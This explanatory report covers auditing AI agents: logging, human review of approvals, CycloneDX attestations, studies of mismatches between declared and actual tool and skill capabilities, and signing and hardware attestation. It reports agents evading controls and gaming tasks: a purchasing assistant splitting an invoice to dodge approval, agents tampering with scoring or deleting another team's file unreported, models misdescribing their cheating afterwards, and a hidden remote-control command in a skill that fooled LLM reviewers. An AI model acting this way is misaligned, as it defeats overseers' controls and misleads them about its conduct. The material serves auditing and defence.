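Protecting a log against later editing doesn't stop the harness from writing false records in the first place. Dai and colleagues gave another harness a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the one before, and made the harness write false records. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Comparing records with a second log kept outside the harness exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks, but the purchasing assistant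 already has a comparable second record in the bank's statement. The statement doesn't show which salaries the assistant looked up, so the auditor would need the database's log for that.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed, however many events the log contains. If the log has a payment of 740 euros and an approval at 10:42 but nothing to connect them, the auditor can't tell whether the approval was for that payment. The paper also reports that agents' records often omit retries and approvals. For the split invoice, the refused request for 600 euros would be the best clue that the two later payments belonged together.

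*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that an action log can't show whether the approver had a real chance to intervene unless there is also a record of who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had. If the payment service releases payments automatically after ten minutes without an answer, both the manifest and the log should include that.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The sample wasn't representative, but the gap is large. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to logging, since Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each tool call and writes a signed record with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

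### How well people review requests

An approval step can be active for every payment and still fail because the approver doesn't look closely. Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

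Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so people may pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. An accounts clerk who sees three payments a day could do much better than the testers.

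Reviewers' attention may decline over months as well as hours. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule out that the agents improved and the reviewers were right to approve more.

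Approval requests sometimes leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 they had approved requests that told them too little. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Similarly, an accounts clerk who sees "740 euros to the paper supplier" could not tell from the request that the supplier's account number had changed the day before. A manifest could record what the approver sees, and the company could test approvers by occasionally sending them a false invoice.

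### An attestation for the approval rule

CycloneDX records attestations, or signed statements backed by evidence, in its `declarations` object. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* explains the main parts.

- A requirement is the rule to be met.
- A claim has a target, such as the payment service, and a predicate, which is what the author asserts about the target.
- Evidence supports the claim and counter-evidence contradicts it. Each item can have an author, a reviewer and an expiry date.
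- Conformance is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the claim meets the requirement, and confidence is a score for how sure the assessor is.
- A signatory affirms the declarations on behalf of an organisation.

Suppose the company's internal auditors test a copy of the payment service with its live settings. They try 20 single payments above 500 euros without approval, and the service holds all of them. They then split a 600-euro invoice into two payments, and both go through.

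```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "definitions": {
    "standards": [ {
      "bom-ref": "payment-rules",
      "name": "Payment rules", "version": "3",
      "requirements": [ {
        "bom-ref": "req-approval", "identifier": "PAY-1",
        "text": "Accounts staff must approve any invoice above 500 euros before payment."
      } ]
    } ]
  },
  "declarations": {
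    "assessors": [ {
      "bom-ref": "internal-audit", "thirdParty": false,
      "organization": { "name": "Example Company" }
    } ],
    "attestations": [ {
      "assessor": "internal-audit",
      "map": [ {
        "requirement": "req-approval",
        "claims": [ "claim-hold" ],
        "conformance": { "score": 0.5,
          "rationale": "Holds single payments but not split ones." },
        "confidence": { "score": 0.9,
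          "rationale": "Tested on a copy with the live settings." }
      } ]
    } ],
    "claims": [ {
      "bom-ref": "claim-hold",
      "target": "payment-service",
      "predicate": "Pays no invoice above 500 euros without approval.",
      "evidence": [ "test-single" ],
      "counterEvidence": [ "test-split" ]
    } ],
    "evidence": [
      { "bom-ref": "test-single",
        "description": "Held 20 of 20 single payments above 500 euros.",
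        "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
        "expires": "2027-03-01T09:00:00Z",
        "author": { "name": "A. Jansen" } },
      { "bom-ref": "test-split",
        "description": "Paid a 600-euro invoice as 300 + 300 without approval.",
        "created": "2026-12-01T11:00:00Z",
        "author": { "name": "A. Jansen" } }
    ],
    "targets": {
      "services": [ { "bom-ref": "payment-service",
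                      "name": "payment-service" } ]
    },
    "affirmation": {
      "statement": "To the best of my knowledge, this is correct.",
      "signatories": [ {
        "name": "M. Visser", "role": "Head of internal audit",
        "organization": { "name": "Example Company" },
        "externalReference": { "type": "electronic-signature",
                               "url": "signatures/visser.png" }
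      } ]
    }
  }
}
```

Whether the split payment counts as counter-evidence depends on the wording of PAY-1. If the requirement said "any payment above 500 euros", the split payment wouldn't count and the service would conform fully.

The score of 0.5 is a judgement because the approval rule has no natural count to base a score on. In OWASP CycloneDX's example, a training requirement that 70 of 100 employees have met scores 0.7. Here, the service passed 20 of 21 tests, which would give 0.95, but the assistant could split any large invoice, which supports a score near zero. Buyers comparing suppliers should therefore read the rationale and counter-evidence before the score.

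A file that gave a conformance score of 1 and no evidence would pass validation, because Ecma International makes nearly every field in the declarations optional. Readers can at least see from the value `false` for `thirdParty` that the company assessed itself. The test result could also be outdated well before it expires in March, because a manager could raise the limit on 2 December.

This attestation supports the claims that the control exists and that, on 1 December, the company had configured it to hold single payments above 500 euros. It doesn't show that the control was active for any real payment, because the auditors tested a copy. Its counter-evidence shows that the control doesn't fully work. To show that the rule was active in November, the auditors could try to match every large payment on the bank's statement with an approval and add the result. If they also sent the approvers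 20 false invoices and reported how many the approvers refused, a reader would have some evidence of how well the review itself works.

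## How often declarations and behaviour disagree

The company's internal auditors found the flaw in the approval rule because they had a copy of the payment service to test. An auditor who has only a supplier's manifest needs to know roughly how often such declarations are wrong. No study appears to have compared a set of agent BOMs with the running agents they describe. However, researchers have compared thousands of tool descriptions and skills (installable packages of instructions, code and metadata that add abilities to an agent) with the code behind them. A program that generates manifests is likely to copy those descriptions.

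### Comparing two sets

Let D be the set of capabilities that someone has declared, and A the set that the software actually implements. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, use these sets to define two kinds of mismatch:

- A minus D contains the undeclared capabilities, which the software has but the declaration leaves out.
- D minus A contains the unused declarations, which the declaration lists but the software doesn't implement.

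Suppose the purchasing assistant's manifest lists reading accounts, sending email and exporting reports. Its software can read accounts, send email and change accounts.

| Capability | In D | In A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read accounts | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Send email | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Change accounts | No | Yes | Undeclared capability |
| Export reports | Yes | No | Unused declaration |

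Several percentages correctly describe this table, depending on what is counted. Two of the four capabilities don't match (50%), and one of the three implemented capabilities is undeclared (33%). If the assistant were the only agent in a study, 100% of agents would have a mismatch.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides capabilities. If it combined reading and changing accounts into one capability, "access accounts", the undeclared capability would disappear from the table even though the software was the same.

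Wu, Li and Liu consider undeclared capabilities the greater risk, because a skill that silently reads credentials is more dangerous than one that lacks a feature it advertises. That is reasonable for tools, but for controls the greater risk is a declared control that the software doesn't implement. If the manifest lists approval for amounts above 500 euros and the software has no approval step, the auditor will rely on a protection that doesn't exist.

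### Text, code and conduct

A declaration can differ from behaviour at three points, and each needs its own evidence.

| Comparison | Example of a mismatch | Evidence an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text against code | The description is "Read invoices", but the code can also delete them | The source code |
| Code against what runs | The published code only reads invoices, but the supplier's server runs another version that can delete them | Tests of the live system |
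| Permitted action against conduct | The assistant may email suppliers, and it tells one that a payment has gone out when it hasn't | Logs and tests of behaviour |

A tool can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. Most of the large studies cover text and code, because researchers can download both from public collections. These studies would not reveal that a database login has more rights than its tool needs, unless the code used those rights.

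### Tool descriptions in MCP servers

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) covers 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 (11.30%) had no description. One likely reason is that the Python development kit can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, so a developer who leaves out the comment publishes a tool without a description.

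Shi and colleagues audited the other 17,030 tools and found that 1,907 (11.20%) were inconsistent. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool.

The study counts a tool as inconsistent if its description and code differ in function, or if the code has effects that the description leaves out. A description too vague to show what the tool does, such as "Process some data", also counts. The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that included functions missing from the code. About a quarter of cases were undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere.

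Some of the mismatches would matter a great deal to an auditor. One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as showing a confirmation prompt and requiring "explicit user approval before execution", but its code submitted the order directly. A tool for converting "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service. Another, described as "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database", ran any command it received and saved the changes.

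The checking software first collects each tool's name, input schema and description, along with the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It also collects the functions that the first one calls, to a depth of three, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the text with the code.

The method prompts a language model twice, once asking whether a tool's description and code are consistent and once asking whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt gives the model both explanations and asks for a final verdict. This helps because language models tend to go along with a question's framing. In a set of 400 tools, human reviewers found 197 that were inconsistent, while the first question alone flagged 97 and the second alone flagged 250.

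Inconsistent tools also tend to occur on the same servers. Of the 775 servers with an inconsistent tool, 348 had more than one, and 183 with three or more accounted for 60.3% of all cases. An auditor who finds one false description should therefore check the server's other tools before moving to other servers.

### How many cases the checker missed

To measure the checker's accuracy, Shi and colleagues took 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed, and two of the researchers examined each tool. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 missed cases among the passed ones. The checker had caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in this sample, and they report a recall (the share of real cases found) of 97.46%.

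That figure is too high for the full collection. The sample contained equal numbers of flagged and passed tools, but passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one in the full collection, so missed cases carry much more weight there. The following correction uses the published counts, but Shi and colleagues did not calculate it.

| | Flagged tools | Passed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the full collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
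| Errors in the sample | 8 of 200 (4%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |
| Estimated errors in the full collection | 76 false alarms | 378 missed cases |
| Estimated inconsistent tools | 1,831 | 378 |

recall = 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

true rate = (1,831 + 378) ÷ 17,030 ≈ 13%

So the checker probably missed about 380 cases, and roughly 13% of the audited tools were inconsistent. The estimate of missed cases is rough because it depends on only five errors. A 95% confidence interval for those errors alone puts recall between 68% and 92% and the true rate of inconsistency between 12% and 16%.

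The checker is still useful to an auditor. A tool from this collection has about a 13% chance of being inconsistent before the check, and about a 2.5% chance after passing it. That risk may be acceptable for a weather tool, but a company would probably want a person to read the code of a tool that makes payments.

### Skills for OpenClaw

Wu, Li and Liu compared D and A for 49,943 skills from the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They took the declared capabilities from each skill's metadata and the implemented ones from its code and instructions. Instructions count as implementation because an agent acts on them, much as a computer runs code.

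Both sets use one list of 29 capabilities, such as reading sensitive files, running shell commands and transmitting credentials. Conventional program analysis handles the code and structured metadata. Claude Opus 4.6 extracts capabilities from ordinary prose, and the software discards any for which the model can't quote a matching passage.

A May 2026 study found at least one deviation in 80.0% of skills. This figure counts skills by name and includes only deviations that the software could sort into groups of similar cases. Counting every skill separately and including the ungrouped deviations raises it to 91.0%. The study found 250,706 deviations in all, about five per skill, and 54% were undeclared capabilities.

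The metadata of one malicious skill, from a separate test collection, declared only that it read, wrote and listed files to edit presentations. One line in a long script contained a disguised command that gave a remote machine control of the user's computer and tried to reconnect every 30 seconds. Two language models reviewed the skill along with the results of the analysis, and both judged it safe. The comparison flagged it because the metadata didn't mention running hidden code.

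Most deviations are less dramatic, and the evidence for some is weak. In 28.7% of them, a skill without any code declared a capability that its instructions didn't appear to use. The model following those instructions might still use it, so calling the declaration unused is partly a guess.

Two people checked whether the evidence for 150 deviations showed that the skill had the claimed capability. Both reached a clear answer on 122, and between 87.7% and 97.5% of those claims were confirmed. Two language models from other companies confirmed a smaller share, averaging 61.1% across a sample of 69 skills. The human check covered only what the skills could do, so it would not have revealed mistakes in reading what the metadata declared.

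Wu, Li and Liu also sorted 163,754 deviations by apparent cause. They attributed 81.1% to oversights by developers and 18.9% to hostile intent. The first group includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, and without those the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

These labels are less certain than the deviations, because nobody validated them. One of the sorting rules counts credential access combined with an outgoing network connection as credential theft. An email skill that sends a token to its own mail server to log in could fit that rule, since the analysis doesn't record where data goes. The opposite error is also possible, because a careful attacker would try to make an undeclared capability look like poor documentation.

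All three researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that benefits if companies worry about unsafe skills. Their conclusion that most deviations are oversights is less alarming than it could have been, and they also publish unflattering validation results. A replication by researchers without a commercial interest would still be valuable, especially for the labels on intent.

### Actions that the task does not need

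A skill can declare everything it does and still do more than the user asked. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a skill's actions with the user's request instead of with the skill's metadata.

One example is a skill called "deep-work", which tracks work sessions on the user's computer and charts them. If a user asks for last week's chart, the skill only needs to read local records. But its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect network settings and the user's command history. Sending the report would be legitimate if the user had asked for that, so the same action can be acceptable in one task and excessive in another.

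The software maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, picks out suspicious actions and writes user requests that should trigger them. It then runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once without the suspicious action. The action counts as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. GPT-5.1 makes both judgements from the request and the records of the runs.

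*SkillScope* started with 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. It found suspicious actions in 8,328 of these and confirmed that 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312, were over-privileged. In 5,092 of the over-privileged skills, the excessive actions came only from the written instructions, so a scanner that read only code would have missed them. A manifest that lists a skill's code but leaves out its instructions therefore omits the more common source of excessive actions.

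The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. In a test on 100 over-privileged skills and 100 acceptable ones, the software found 95 of the first group and wrongly flagged 6 of the second. If it wrongly flagged 6% of the acceptable skills in the full collection, nearly 4,000 of the 6,590 skills it flagged there would be false alarms. But when the researchers manually checked 300 of those flagged skills, they judged about 94% of the verdicts correct. Perhaps the acceptable skills in the first test were unusually hard to judge, or people are more lenient towards a verdict they have already seen. The manual check covered only flagged skills, so the number of over-privileged skills the software missed is unknown.

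### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of these three results would be meaningless, because the studies count different things.

| | Shi and colleagues | Wu, Li and Liu | *SkillScope* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tool | Skill | Skill |
| Comparison | Description against code | Metadata against code and instructions | Actions against the user's request |
| Main language model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
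| Published rate | 11.2% of audited tools, 35% of servers | 80.0% or 91.0% of skills | 9.6% of skills |

Changing only the unit being counted can triple the rate of disagreement, as the figures for tools and servers show. A skill has even more chances to fail under Wu, Li and Liu's method, because a mismatch in any one of 29 capabilities is enough.

The definitions also lead to opposite verdicts on the same software. If a skill needs to read a settings file but its metadata doesn't mention this, Wu, Li and Liu would count a deviation, while *SkillScope* would find nothing wrong because the task requires the file. The verdicts would be reversed for a skill that declares that it uploads reports and does so when nobody asked. *SkillScope* took some of its skills from ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, so the two samples probably overlap. The gap between 80.0% and 9.6% therefore probably comes mostly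 from the definitions.

The choice of language model as judge is another source of variation. *SkillScope* tested four models on the same 507 over-privileged actions. They detected between 428 and 472 of these and raised between 23 and 70 false alarms. Two studies using the same definition and sample could therefore report different rates if they used different judges.

For an auditor checking tool entries in a manifest, the MCP study is the most relevant of the three because it tests the text the manifest is likely to copy. Its 13% estimate applies to public Python servers, and the rate for a company's own tools could be higher or lower.

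### How declarations drift

Each of these studies examined its collection at one point in time, so their results don't show whether a false description was wrong from the start or became wrong when the code changed. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which assessed the quality of MCP descriptions, has the same limitation and recommends tracking descriptions over time. Several longitudinal studies published since then measure how often things change rather than how often an approved manifest becomes false.

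Tools often change over the life of a server. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. Of the tools in the servers' initial versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% were no longer in use. More than half of the tool entries in manifests from the initial versions would therefore need correction. These figures aren't monthly or yearly rates, and the sample includes only servers that the researchers could run.

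*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is broader but less detailed, covering all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 36.4% had changed the description. The 51.1% includes 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their name. The protocol does not notify agents already using such a server that it has moved.

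Kraishan does not suggest that these moves were malicious, and most were probably routine. But neither the registry nor an agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The description figure needs more caution because it includes spelling corrections and leaves out servers with only one version. About 15% of all servers in the registry had changed their description.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% of servers changed their description and 11.9% changed some part of their entry. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

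Because of this unevenness, forecasting from the daily rate overstates how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, 35.8% would have changed at least once after 30 days, three times what Bharti measured. New servers changed most often, so an auditor has more reason to recheck a tool published last week than one that has been stable for months.

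Bharti also ran a scanner that assessed these descriptions, and compared its 18,543 current verdicts with the registry. For 747 of them (4.0%), the server no longer published the text that the scanner had assessed. Of those verdicts, 379 were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry. An audit can therefore be out of date from the start unless the auditor confirms that the text under review is still in use.

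Neither registry study shows whether the tools themselves changed. The registry holds a description of each server, at most 100 characters long, but not the tool descriptions that a model reads. A server could add a tool for deleting invoices without changing its registry entry.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, came closer to measuring behaviour under a fixed declaration. They sent test inputs to 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers and recorded the responses, then repeated the test eleven times over eleven weeks with the servers' version numbers fixed. Apart from details that normally vary, such as timestamps, the responses of 7 tools (12%) changed. Three of these changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, perhaps because a library the server relied on had changed.

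A hash of the tool description would have missed a change that affected only the responses. With so few tools, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 23%, and the range would be wider if tools on one server tend to change together. Some of the changes may have been harmless. But the test would not detect a tool that began secretly copying every email to a stranger if it kept returning the usual confirmation.

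In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some of an agent's tools with altered copies that had the same descriptions. The altered tools affected 15 of 16 tasks. Checking the tools' responses before use reduced this to 9, but the agent's success rate did not change, so a company that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the difference.

These studies cover tools and servers, which are only part of an agent. No one appears to have followed companies' approved agents over several months to see how soon changes to prompts, credentials or approval limits make their manifests inaccurate.

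### Permitted actions and conduct

An agent can stay within every permission in an accurate manifest and still behave badly, as the assistant did when it split a 600-euro invoice to avoid needing approval. How often this happens depends heavily on the model.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

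In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A manifest could correctly list the agent's permission to delete files there and still include no sign of this mistake, because a list of tools and permissions doesn't show how an agent will choose which files to delete.

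Suppose two companies run purchasing assistants with identical tools, credentials and approval rules, one on GPT-6.2 Astra and the other on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their manifests would differ only in the model details. An auditor could use the model's name to look up its test results, so it is worth recording the exact version. But those results come from Gray Swan's scenarios, which use other tools and instructions, so they may not predict how either assistant will handle a refused invoice.

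AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found cheating in every model it tested for this behaviour. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, from July 2026, reports rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. AISI used cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and definitions differ.

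Asking the agent afterwards what it did is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An auditor checking whether the purchasing assistant splits invoices would do better to refuse it a 600-euro payment in a test environment, watch what it does next, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.

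## Generating, signing and enforcing manifests

Developers write and change a tool's description separately from its code, so the two can stop matching. The same can happen to a manifest and its agent. A company can reduce the mismatch by generating the manifest from the agent's files, tying a signed copy to the running agent, and setting the agent's limits directly from the manifest.

### Three ways to produce a manifest

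Three methods can produce the purchasing assistant's manifest, and each misses different facts. Someone who knows the assistant can write the manifest by hand, a static scanner can read the source code and configuration without running the assistant, and a runtime observer can record what the assistant does while it works.

| Fact about the assistant | Hand-written | Static scan | Runtime observation |
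|---|---|---|---|
| It pays supplier invoices | Known to the author | At best a guess from the prompt | Only suggested by what it does |
| The PDF reader relies on 12 smaller libraries | Easily forgotten | Usually found | Found if the libraries load |
| A startup setting chooses the email server | Found if the author looks | Missed | Found when the assistant connects |
| The database login can write | Found if the author checks | Missed | Found only if the assistant writes |
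| One tool can delete old records at year end | Easily forgotten | Found in the code | Missed in November |
| Payments above 500 euros need approval | Known, but perhaps out of date | Found if the rule is in the scanned files | Suggested when a large payment waits |

A company will probably need all three, and can use CycloneDX's citations to record which method supplied each entry.

### What static scanners find

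CycloneDX maintains its own generator, cdxgen, which creates, validates, signs and verifies bills of materials in versions 1.5 to 1.7 of the format. It can also export them to SPDX 3.0.1. It has seven rules for agents, which mostly examine instruction files and skills. They flag:

- hidden Unicode characters, which can conceal instructions from a human reviewer
- public MCP servers for which the file doesn't mention any login
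- MCP servers that the bill of materials doesn't declare
- tunnels that open a developer's local MCP server to the internet
- unofficial MCP packages
- passwords or access tokens in the text
- instruction files that are about to ship with a product.

The rule on undeclared MCP servers is the most useful to an auditor, because it compares the instructions with the inventory. But as CycloneDX wrote it, the rule raises a warning only if the bill of materials contains neither an MCP package nor an MCP service found in the source code. Suppose the purchasing assistant's instructions mention the accounts server and the email server, but the bill of materials lists a package only for the accounts server. The rule raises no warning, although the email server is undeclared. A stricter rule would look for a separate entry for each server.

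*AgentBOM*, an open-source scanner, looks for model providers, models, agent frameworks, prompts, MCP settings and sensitive capabilities such as shell or database access. It also infers which of these capabilities the agent can reach, and gives a confidence level. Because the scanner never runs the code, it is safe to use on a stranger's repository, but it doesn't evaluate dynamic configuration. For example, it can't record an email server whose address the assistant reads from a setting at startup. It skips files larger than 1 MB.

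A scanner that reads only configuration files misses even more. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) tests a program that warns of errors in these files. In 175 samples, about 52% of its warnings were correct when it read only the configuration, compared with at least 96% when it also read the Python code. For CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python, the share of correct warnings rose from 5% to 100%. The test measured false warnings rather than missing manifest entries, but a scanner that doesn't read the Python files also can't list the tools defined in them.

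A different project with almost the same name, koda-ai-studio's *agent-bom*, marks some links in its map of an agent as modelled rather than observed, and warns against treating incomplete evidence as a clean result. Auditors should apply that warning to every scanner, since an empty list of findings may mean only that the scanner couldn't read the relevant file.

Better scanners will miss less, but no scanner can catch everything. *AgenticOS* (2026) points out that predicting the behaviour of arbitrary code is undecidable, meaning no program can do it correctly in every case. Static analysis therefore can't rule out that an agent declared as a data-analysis tool also searches the network for passwords.

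### What observation adds

*AgentSpy* (2026) runs an agent on a given task inside a small virtual machine and applies rules to its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to an address. This method would find the purchasing assistant's email server however the company had configured it, because the assistant must connect to the server to send email.

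An observer can record only what happens during the test, so it can miss code that attackers have written to run only on a particular date or for a particular customer. It also can't record what happens inside a tool that runs on another firm's machines.

### What a signature covers

A program signs a manifest by hashing the file and combining the hash with the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of that private key signed this exact file.

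A valid signature doesn't show that a manifest is true, complete or current. If a manager raises an approval limit on Tuesday, Monday's signature on the old limit remains valid, so an auditor needs a date and a way to check for a newer version. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

Signing is still worthwhile, because the supplier can't later deny having made the claim.

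### Build provenance and AIBoMGen

Build provenance is a signed record of how a piece of software was built. in-toto, a widely used framework for such records, treats production as a series of steps. Whoever carries out a step signs a file listing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A separate plan lists the required steps and who may perform them. An auditor can then check that the output of each step is the input of the next, and that the software in use is the output of the last step.

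The *AgentBOM* scanner's release has an in-toto attestation, recorded in a public log, that links the package's hash to a particular version of the source code and to the automated workflow that published it. Anyone who downloads the scanner can use the attestation to confirm that the package came from that workflow, but not that the scanner finds every tool in an agent.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) applies the same idea to training a model. Normally, a developer trains a model and then writes its model card, so readers have to trust the developer. With AIBoMGen, the developer sends the data, the starting model and the settings to a separate platform, which trains the model in a closed container, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record. The platform then signs an AI-BOM in CycloneDX format that refers to this record. Anyone can later submit the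 AI-BOM, or one of the files it covers, to check whether it has changed.

Producing the AI-BOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The main drawback is that developers can't run their own code on the platform, because they might use it to falsify the record. The prototype therefore supports only classification and regression on tables and images in TensorFlow.

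Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform checks the structure of a dataset but not its quality or the intent behind it, so someone who submits deliberately misleading data in the correct format will receive a valid, signed AI-BOM for the resulting model. They also note that trust in the signature depends on the platform's operator. The prototype signs everything with one key pair, and anyone who stole the private key or broke out of the training container could produce false records.

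The AI-BOM covers only training. If the purchasing assistant used a small model to sort invoices, an auditor could hash that model's file and match it to the AI-BOM. That would show where the file came from, but not which tools the assistant has or which login those tools use. *Proof of Execution* (2026) similarly distinguishes build records, which are records of how a file was built, from a live agent, which acts online and may behave differently each time.

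### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, an auditor can confirm that an agent is running specific, unmodified code without visiting the machine, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. When a program loads there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that stays inside the chip. The auditor sends a new random number for the hardware to include in its report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The auditor then compares the hash in the report with that of the approved program.

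*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) extends this from the program to most of the agent. Its system, Omega, hashes the agent's code, the model and any adaptations of it, the policy, the user's input and the result. If the purchasing assistant ran on Omega, the auditor could match these hashes to the ones in its manifest, which an ordinary signature on the manifest doesn't make possible.

Attestation can also help when a supplier wants to keep its agent secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) places a private agent inside a public program that applies a guardrail, a check on the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware attests to the public program and to a hash of each response. A customer can then verify that the declared guardrail ran for a given response without seeing the agent's prompt or code. The guardrail may still have missed something,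 because the attestation shows only that it ran.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a valid digital identity while running a compromised model. It also argues that verified hardware isn't enough, and that governance requires attestation of the agent's capabilities. For example, the spending limit on the purchasing assistant's banking key is a setting at the bank, so a hash of the assistant's code and model stays the same if the bank removes the limit.

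Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided such hardware in their prototype because it adds cost, ties users to particular machines and has a history of security flaws. They think it could be added later to let developers run more of their own code.

### When the model sits behind an API

The purchasing assistant's model, like those of many agents, runs on an outside supplier's machines. The company can attest to its own program, the system prompt and the model name that the program requests, but its hardware cannot verify which model answers. If the supplier replaced the model and kept the name, every hash on the company's side would still match.

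| Evidence | What it ties the manifest to | What it shows about a model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the manifest | The holder of a key | Only what the signer believes or claims |
| in-toto build record | The package that the company built | Nothing |
| AI-BOM made during training | A model file | The file's origin, but not that the supplier uses it |
| Hardware attestation by the company | The program now running | The model name that the program requests |
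| Hardware attestation by the supplier | The model now loaded | Which model is loaded, if the report covers it |

Attestation from the supplier would be the most direct solution, but the customer can't produce it. *AI Identity* also describes SVIP, a method for verifying that a specific model produced a given output. Without either, the auditor should treat the model entry as an unverified claim by the supplier and periodically repeat some behavioural tests, since a changed model may answer them differently.

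### Comparing versions before release

A company can compare a new manifest with the last approved one before it releases the agent. Dutta and Moharir's program does this reliably for declared fields, but it can't detect undeclared changes. Generating the new manifest from a fresh scan of the code helps, because the scan may find a tool that a developer added but forgot to declare, such as one for changing bank details. The comparison will then show the addition.

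Both open-source scanners can run whenever a developer proposes a change to the code. The one from koda-ai-studio reports what has changed since the last scan, and it can also run every week to find newly published flaws in old packages. A company can give *AgentBOM* a policy file that, for example, forbids shell access and requires a sandbox and human approval. The company can also set the check to fail when the scanner finds a high risk.

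A requirement for human approval is weaker here than it appears, because the scanner can find at most code or documentation for an approval step. The check also runs only when the company's own code changes, so it won't run when a database login gains wider access or an email tool is rewritten.

### Refusing a deployment

An admission rule is a check that software must pass before a system will run it. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a working example on Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines, called a cluster. The cluster rejected a model even though it was signed with the key that the cluster trusts, because the model's AI-BOM declared version 3 of the GPL licence and the site allows only the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences.

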